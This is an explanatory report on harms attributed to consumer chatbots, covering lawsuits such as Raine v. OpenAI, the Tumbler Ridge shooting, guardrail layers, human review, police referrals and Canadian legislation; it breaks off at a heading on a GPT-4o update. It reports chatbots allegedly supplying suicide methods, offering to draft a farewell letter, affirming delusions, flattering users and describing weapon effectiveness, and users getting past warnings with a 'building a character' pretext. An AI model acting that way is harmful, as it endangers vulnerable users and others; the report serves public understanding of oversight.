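# Human oversight, incident reporting and guardrails for consumer chatbots

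## What harms are attributed to consumer chatbots, and what safeguards do they have?

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers directly to the public. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general assistants, which people use for homework, letters, code and advice. Character.AI users talk with invented personalities, many of them based on characters from films and games. It is the usual example of a companion chatbot, meaning one designed for, or capable of, sustaining a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. A general assistant can also fit this definition, because one that remembers a user from one day to the next can become a confidant even if nobody designed it as one. State laws define "companion chatbot" differently.

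Usually no one else reads a person's chatbot conversations as they happen. That privacy is part of the appeal for someone who is lonely or ashamed, and it is also why some families found out about the conversations only after a death. Since 2023, relatives, police and state officials have connected chatbot conversations with suicides, killings and psychotic episodes. Lawsuits have multiplied, and on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted that many of the claims resemble ones the states had recently settled with Meta, and counted five more complaints from private plaintiffs in the same week.

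### Kinds of alleged harm

Broadly, an incident is an event in which a chatbot's output or failure to act caused or plausibly contributed to harm, though laws set their own narrower definitions. The alleged incidents fall into about six kinds, and a single case often involves more than one.

The litigation centers on self-harm, which chatbots are accused of encouraging or failing to discourage. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether to commit suicide, that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it later helped schedule social media posts to appear after his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI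 Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Habib attributes the death to long philosophical exchanges that, he says, persuaded his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer.

A chatbot can also feed delusions by agreeing with them. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. He believed she was plotting a poisoning, and ChatGPT's replies had affirmed that belief. OpenAI asked a federal court to halt one of the resulting suits in favor of related cases in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, Daily Journal reported, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk of harm to others may differ from what it knew about the risk of self-harm.

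Emotional dependence is harder to classify because it often leads to other harms. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Setzer's mother alleges in a lawsuit that the teenager had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI persona modeled on a television character and had become increasingly isolated. The judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Another Character.AI case involves sexual content with a minor. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado, who died by suicide in November 2023, had sexually explicit conversations with several of the site's characters, and the characters often started them.

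Chatbots are also accused of helping people commit violence. Before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman consulted ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and chat logs include advice, given shortly before the attack, on making the weapon operational. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. Families of those killed and injured in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

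The last kind of harm is bad medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in early 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a similar suit by the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose. They say that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn about lethal combinations.

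### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case also has the most detailed public allegations about safeguards. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines later expanded their claims in the *First Amended Complaint*, drafted by their lawyers, Edelson PC. Most of the Raines' allegations below come from that complaint.

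Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry. By late fall the conversations had turned to anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, continued after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and answered technical questions about his preparations on the last night. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his bedroom so that someone would find it and intervene, ChatGPT pleaded with him not to leave it out. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT offered to help him write them a letter.

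The Raines attribute this to OpenAI's decisions about the product. They point to ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, and its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They also point to changes in the Model Spec, the published document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. By the family's account, ChatGPT at first followed a rule to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. The Raines note that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by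 April. The timing fits their theory, but it would also fit a worsening crisis that drove his use, and the two are hard to tell apart from one person's history.

The Raines also describe OpenAI's monitoring, which bears directly on whether people at the company could have intervened. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that label a message or conversation, for example as showing a risk of self-harm. The Raines allege that these scored every message Adam sent and flagged 377 of them for self-harm content. A flag is an automated signal that a conversation or account may need attention. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet Adam's final photograph, of a noose, scored 0%. The family says OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the same product routinely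 refused requests for copyrighted text. If their account is right, the software missed the most important single item, and although it detected the trend, nothing happened as a result.

In its court response on November 25, 2025, excerpted in Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI mainly argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam had described reaching out to people who ignored his cries for help, and that he had sought information about suicide elsewhere, including from at least one other AI platform.

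OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Its terms of use prohibit use by people under 18 without a parent's consent, use for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing safety measures. Adam had got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". OpenAI also defended its testing of GPT-4o and invoked Section 230, the federal statute that has largely protected online platforms from suits over content on their sites. How the statute applies to text a company's own model generates is unsettled. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

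ChatGPT may have made more than 100 crisis referrals, which are suggestions that a user contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, and also have written everything the Raines quote. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so the two sides' numbers together give roughly one referral for every dozen mentions. Neither count shows whether the referrals came at the moments that mattered. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what should become public.

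The case has not reached trial. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) grouped it with 11 others to be handled together, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also froze most activity in all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal counted 33 suits in the group by December 1, 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but a customer harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence.

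### Allegation, association and cause

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish between allegations, associations and causes. An allegation is a claim that no court has yet tested. All the cases above rest on allegations to some degree, though chat logs support some of them. An association is a pattern in which two things tend to occur together. For example, people who use chatbots heavily may also have worse mental health. That could be because the chatbot harms them, because distress drives them to the chatbot, or because something else, such as losing a job, leads to both heavy use and worse mental health. Establishing that a chatbot caused a harm requires showing that the harm would have been avoided, or at least less likely, had the chatbot behaved differently.

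Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote, but they are poor evidence of what the user would have done otherwise. Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since about the age of 11, which supports OpenAI's claim that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. But safeguards exist precisely for people already at risk, and what happens on a given night can still lead someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts to act on them, or keep them from doing so. In a California civil case, the jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one.

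### How many people are involved

In October 2025, when it had a little over 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The last column below applies the same shares to that number.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users (October 2025) | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
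|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Even a tiny share of users can therefore equal the population of a large city. The groups may overlap, and since these are weekly figures, the number of different people over a year is presumably higher. The last column is accurate only if the shares have held steady since October 2025, a period in which OpenAI changed its models and its user base grew by half.

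OpenAI also made these estimates itself, and signs this rare are hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand users without these signs would add about 1.2 million people to a true count of 1.8 million.

The table shows an association at most, because distressed people turn to whatever is at hand. The World Health Organization puts suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. If OpenAI's users died at that rate, and its chatbot had no effect on any of them, some 108,000 would still die by suicide each year, and many would leave chat logs behind. A list of deaths, however long, is therefore not enough to establish whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Particular conversations may still have done great damage.

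### One message, layer by layer

A guardrail is any measure that limits or changes what a chatbot says, from training to filters to ending a chat. Companies combine several guardrails with monitoring that runs in the background. The layers and their order vary by product, but the general arrangement is similar. Suppose a 15-year-old, after an hour of history homework, types at one in the morning that nobody would notice if they were gone.

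The deepest layer is model training, which the company finished before the conversation began. During training, developers reward certain kinds of answer so that the model tends to produce them, and a well-trained model will probably respond to this message with concern and a crisis referral. It can use the whole conversation and anything the memory feature supplies. It cannot check whether the user is telling the truth, as the "building a character" excuse shows, and it gets no information about what the user does after closing the app. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this training can also become less effective as a conversation gets longer.

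The next safeguard is a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, covering what tone the model should take and how it should handle certain subjects. Users do not normally see these instructions. Staff can rewrite them quickly, without retraining the model. But they write them in advance for a very large number of users, so the instructions contain nothing about a particular teenager, and the model may not follow them reliably.

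An input classifier then scores the teenager's message for self-harm risk, and an output classifier scores the model's reply, which matters when an innocent-looking question draws a dangerous answer. Classifiers detect explicit words easily but may give a low score to an oblique remark about not being noticed, particularly if they score each message separately. Developers decide separately how the product responds to a high score. It might block the reply, add a crisis line's number, switch to a more cautious model, or only record a flag. According to the Raines, OpenAI's software recorded hundreds of flags and the conversations continued.

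Age prediction estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from signals such as stated age, topics and hours of activity, and applies stricter settings if so. It can identify a teenager who lied about their age at sign-up, but it can also mistake an adult for a child or miss a child who shares a parent's account. Parental controls offer some of the same protection, but only in families that set them up. OpenAI introduced its controls after the Raine suit, and they include alerts to a parent when the company determines that a teenager may be in distress.

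Account-level monitoring analyzes a user's messages across conversations. It can therefore detect a rise from two or three bleak messages a week to 20, which is far more significant than a single bleak message at one in the morning. This makes it the layer best placed to detect a decline like the one the Raines describe. However, it covers only one account, so it misses what the user writes on a second account or to a rival chatbot, and anything in their life that they never typed.

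Finally, a flag may lead to human review, in which trained staff read the conversation and decide whether to do nothing, suspend the account, or make a police referral, which means voluntarily reporting the user to law enforcement rather than answering a warrant. A person can often tell a novelist's research from a real plan when software may not. But reviewers see only the conversations that the software flags, often too late to intervene, and they know nothing about the user beyond what is in the account. They also read things that users believed were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

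### Three proposed remedies

Critics, lawmakers and some of the companies have proposed three broad remedies. The first is stronger human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a deployed chatbot does, judge it, and change or stop it. This includes human review and the authority to withdraw a faulty model. The second is public reporting of what goes wrong, which California's law on companion chatbots will require in a limited form from July 2027. The third is stricter guardrails, so that the chatbot refuses more requests, refers more people to crisis lines, or ends more conversations.

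Human oversight, incident reporting and guardrails depend on one another. Reviewers cannot read a billion people's conversations, so they rely on classifiers to flag some for review, and a company can report only the incidents that its software, its staff or a grieving family noticed. Judging from incident counts whether a new guardrail has helped also requires knowing the total number of users or conversations. If strict guardrails lead people to disguise what they mean or move to a chatbot with fewer limits, reviewers get fewer useful flags, and the published count of incidents may fall while the harm continues elsewhere.

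## How do company staff review conversations, and whom can they alert?

The Raines say that hundreds of flags on their son's messages led to nothing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what is supposed to happen after a flag. The company posted it on April 28, eleven weeks after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous summer without telling the police. The post is the company's description of its own procedure and contains no figures, so it does not show how often the process works as described.

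### From flag to decision

Before staff review conversations, OpenAI's detection software analyzes what people write and how they behave. It uses classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it. They read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI relies on these reviewers to judge intent. For example, a question about how long police usually take to reach a rural school could come from a worried parent, a thriller writer or a person planning an attack, and the earlier messages may be the only way to tell. OpenAI says reviewers have limited access to user information, work inside secure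 systems and have a duty of confidentiality.

A reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it a low priority. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans them, which can mean closing all their accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user.

The reviewer can also pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI reserves this for a small subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", presumably a fixed set of factors, which OpenAI does not list. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

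Reviewers assess both whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether somebody is in danger. A teenager who types that nobody would notice if they were gone may be in great danger without having broken any rule. Someone who spends an hour trying to get bomb instructions out of ChatGPT to impress friends has broken several rules, but may not be a danger to anyone. A ban addresses only the rule-breaking, because it takes away the chatbot without changing the person's plans, weapons or state of mind.

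OpenAI did not say in April how many flags its software raises, how many people review them, how long a flag waits for review or how often appeals succeed. It described appeals only for enforcement decisions such as bans. If OpenAI reports a user to the police, the user has to take the matter up with them.

### Parents and trusted contacts

Staff can alert three kinds of outsider: a parent, a person the user has chosen, or the police. The conditions differ a good deal.

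| | Parent | Trusted Contact | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which users | Teens whose account a parent has linked | Adults who have named someone | Anyone |
| Reason for the alert | Possible acute distress; since July 2026, also an account closed over violence | A serious concern about self-harm | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Consent | The family links the accounts | The user chooses the contact, who must accept | None |
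| What the recipient learns | Only what a parent needs to support the teen | That self-harm came up, without chat details | Can include the user's own messages |

OpenAI introduced parental alerts first, in the fall of 2025, as part of ChatGPT's parental controls. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can change the teenager's settings but cannot read the conversations. If OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. In July 2026 it added an alert for parents when it deactivates a teen's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Some outside testers never received alerts they expected.

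OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, which the company began rolling out on May 7, 2026. A user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays inactive until that person accepts, and either side can withdraw later.

If the software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason for it, suggests checking in, and links to advice on handling such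 conversations. The message doesn't include a transcript or any details from the chat.

OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour. That is fast for a process in which a person reviews each case before an alert is sent, but an hour can still be too long for someone in crisis. It is also only a target, and OpenAI did not include a record of how often it meets it.

Warning the user first respects their choice and may prompt them to reach out to the friend before OpenAI does. But a user who does not want help might respond to the warning by removing the friend as their contact. Users can do this in the settings at any time, and OpenAI does not mention an exception for someone who has just been warned.

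The larger limitation is that people must think to sign up while they are well enough to plan for being unwell, and they need somebody to name. The most isolated users, who may rely most on a chatbot, are the least likely to have such a person. The alert also covers only self-harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. When a user endangers someone else, as he did, the only alert OpenAI describes is the one to the police.

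### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented decision not to call the police is one OpenAI made in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described it in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken the usage policies, but did not refer the case to law enforcement because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

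paNOW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the posts that led to the ban included scenarios of gun violence. An essay, *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, puts the number of employees who knew about the account at roughly a dozen. If that is right, several people had the chance to object, and the outcome was not one reviewer's mistake. The process ran as OpenAI had designed it and still led only to a ban.

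The shooter got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Canadian police alleged that the former user, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 on February 10, 2026, before taking her own life (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI contacted the police about the account after the killings. Ten days later, the Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier ban. Solomon called the company to Ottawa to explain its thresholds for going to the police, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings, and he backed a single national threshold for AI companies.

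O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting, on February 26. It made four commitments:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, working with the Canadian government and outside experts.
- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct distressed users to help in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would get better at catching banned users who return, and would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

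O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack but might still pose a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

The wording suggests that the test changed from credible and imminent *planning*, which reviewers looked for in June 2025, to credible and imminent *risk*. A person who repeatedly describes fantasies of shooting people but never mentions a place or date would probably not meet the first test but might meet the second.

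O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the looser criteria "several months ago". If so, the company was probably already using them, or at least working on them, before the shooting, although Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented them as something it would now adopt. She did not mention anyone going back over accounts that reviewers had closed under the old criteria. Looser criteria that apply only to new flags miss people whose conversations had already worried the company enough to ban them. Rereading those cases would have been an obvious use of the new criteria, and it might have turned up this one.

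None of this shows that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had the information roughly eight months before the attack, but nobody can know what they would have done with it. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today was also made with hindsight. When the reviewers assessed the account, they did not know which of the many people who write about gun violence would go on to kill.

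The chatbot's replies received less attention until September 2026, when the magazine Mother Jones published details of the alleged conversations. In one, ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, Karadeglija reported in *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (2026). If the magazine is right, the model's training also failed, since OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse planning help that could meaningfully enable violence. Solomon's office said he had not known about those specific conversations. He had met OpenAI's representatives seven months earlier to find out what had gone wrong.

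### What Canada did next

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account, and AI companies have no reporting duty comparable to those in some other fields. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals must report when a patient poses a serious threat.

On June 10, 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers large social media platforms and major chatbots. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but noted that it lacks a requirement her province had asked for, that AI companies report violent content to the police. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, told her that the government wants guidelines on what platforms should report, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online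 safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Section 58 of the bill's first-reading text, from the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot company to give a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to set out the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each agency notified and the circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan without the circumstances of each notification or anything else about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation.

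The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by admitting that it has none. The public would still know more than it does now about some companies, and those without a policy would be under some pressure to write one.

Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt themselves or others, and to direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. No company reviewer has to read the conversation, and nobody calls the police. But the user can ignore the suggestion, and that is when a police referral matters.

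The September reports renewed the pressure. Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

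The bill is still in committee. Members planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*) and will turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). MediaPolicy.ca expects two disputes to dominate, over the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, and neither is about whether chatbot companies must call the police. As of December 2026, OpenAI therefore still sets its own referral criteria in Canada and can change them again.

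### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". That is a little over two a day, or about one for every six million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

It is hard to conclude much more than that. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the company left out. OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. It also did not give the total number of users or conversations from which the referrals were drawn. The most useful total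 would be the number of accounts that reached the deeper investigation. Two hundred referrals out of 250 investigations would suggest that OpenAI readily contacts the police, while 200 out of 50,000 would suggest that it is very reluctant to do so.

Counts of two kinds of error are also missing. One is a referral that sends armed officers to the home of someone who was venting or writing fiction. The other, as in Tumbler Ridge, is a decision not to refer a conversation to police when the person later hurts someone. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report from early 2027 but has not committed to including either number.

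OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals help. One of them, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026, BBC News Brasil), is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the state police, the messages he exchanged with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, which told the state police.

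According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's reporting, the state police received the information on June 16 and treated it as urgent because it suggested that the father meant to act by June 20. They arrested him on June 19. They found a rope tied into a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances in his house. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything the platform had reported turned out to be true.

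If the police are right, a child is alive because a reviewer read a conversation and acted on it with a day to spare. But the physical evidence is weaker than the police summary implies. A noose supports the fear of suicide but does not establish a plan to kill the boy, and investigators were still waiting for test results on what they had seized. Some of the messages are also ambiguous. In one, the man wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person refused because a child was involved. In another, he wrote that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from, which could also be a request for help.

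He denies intending to harm his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so it does not mean he was found to be harmless. By late September, prosecutors had brought no charges and the investigation was continuing.

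In his strongest objection, the lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. "Yes, before the 20th" means something different as an announcement than as the answer to a leading question. Without the replies, a reader also can't tell whether the chatbot calmed the man, encouraged him or was playing a part in a story he had set up. In the Raine case, OpenAI itself complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. Leaving out the replies means the company discloses less about a user, but it also omits the part that could embarrass the company.

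The same thing seems to have happened in Florida. OpenAI's second link was to a television report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. This may be the case in IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report on a prosecution in the same county. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned to raping and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI tipped off the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies. By then he was also threatening her family.

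This case is stronger evidence for referrals than the Brazilian one because, besides the chats, there were screenshots the woman had kept of harassing and threatening messages he sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, in a deal that gave him eight years of probation and no prison time. But a referral that goes through a federal agency can take a while to reach an officer who can visit someone in person. It is unclear from the published dates how much of the delay came from OpenAI and how much from the FBI.

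### Ending the chat automatically

OpenAI's October announcement also included a measure that comes well before any call to the police. ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a conversation that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT ends several of its chats for this reason. The company is working on an alert to parents when it pauses a teen's account. It said the new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks but gave no date for the parent alert.

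Ending a chat affects the user much less than a ban or a visit from the police, so OpenAI can do it much earlier and on weaker evidence. It also stops the model from supplying more material to someone who is working themselves up, which Mother Jones alleges the model did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But the model might have calmed the person down or given them a crisis line if the chat had continued. As Bot Mutiny noted, OpenAI did not define the warning signs and said it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. Until it can, its software will sometimes end chats with novelists, or with frightened people describing somebody else's threats.

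According to the announcement, when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, the conversation can continue, but ChatGPT will answer more cautiously on subjects that could be misused.

### What other companies disclose

Google and Meta both have general rules on warning the authorities, which they wrote before they had chatbots. Google's rule, which covers all its services, allows the company to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. It lists bomb threats and school shootings as examples. Meta's rules for its social networks commit it to working with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. These thresholds are broad, and they do not address the problem OpenAI's reviewers faced in June 2025, which was how to handle someone who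 describes violence at length to a chatbot but names no victim.

Character.AI's best-known measures concern minors. In late 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Earlier that year it had introduced a weekly email to parents that showed how long their teenager spent on the site and with which characters, but not what they said. The email can reveal a habit, but it is not designed to alert parents to a crisis.

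Anthropic has reported at least two Claude users to the police, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the cases. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this the company's safeguards process "working as intended". The man told a local newspaper he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him.

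Six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one morning that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them because of their severity, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The sheriff said the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. As of October 5, Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

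Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so both would probably have met even OpenAI's older, stricter test. We can therefore infer little from these cases about how Anthropic would handle one like Tumbler Ridge. The San Francisco referral is also odd because it took more than three days. Perhaps nobody read the messages until after the weekend, or perhaps reviewers read them at once and did not think the danger was immediate. The San Francisco threat was also against Anthropic's own staff, so the company could judge the danger better but was less impartial.

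Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for reporting conversations. He writes that its policies cover what it may disclose, but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers read and choose not to report. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

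## What would make human oversight meaningful?

When OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged conversation, they judge whether the user has broken the rules and might hurt someone. The same conversation also contains evidence about ChatGPT, but overseeing the product is a different job from finding people who are dangerous or in danger and deciding what to do about each of them. Product oversight means finding out where the chatbot behaves badly and then changing or withdrawing it, which protects everyone who would have run into the same fault.

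Adam Raine's family says ChatGPT offered to help him write a letter to his parents about his death. A reviewer overseeing users would have seen a boy in danger, but one overseeing the product would also have seen that the model could offer to draft farewell letters for teenagers, and would have wanted to know how many others had received the same offer.

Companies' published accounts of human review are almost entirely about users. In April 2026 OpenAI listed the possible outcomes of a review, and none amounts to a finding that the model gave a bad answer. OpenAI also tests models before releasing them and says it strengthens them "in response to observed usage". But it does not describe how a reviewer who sees an appalling reply would get it to the people who can retrain the model, or say whether anyone counts such replies. Police in Brazil and Florida apparently received the users' messages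 without ChatGPT's replies, as one would expect from a process built to examine users.

Monitoring users also misses faults that appear while users are behaving normally. OpenAI had one of those in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

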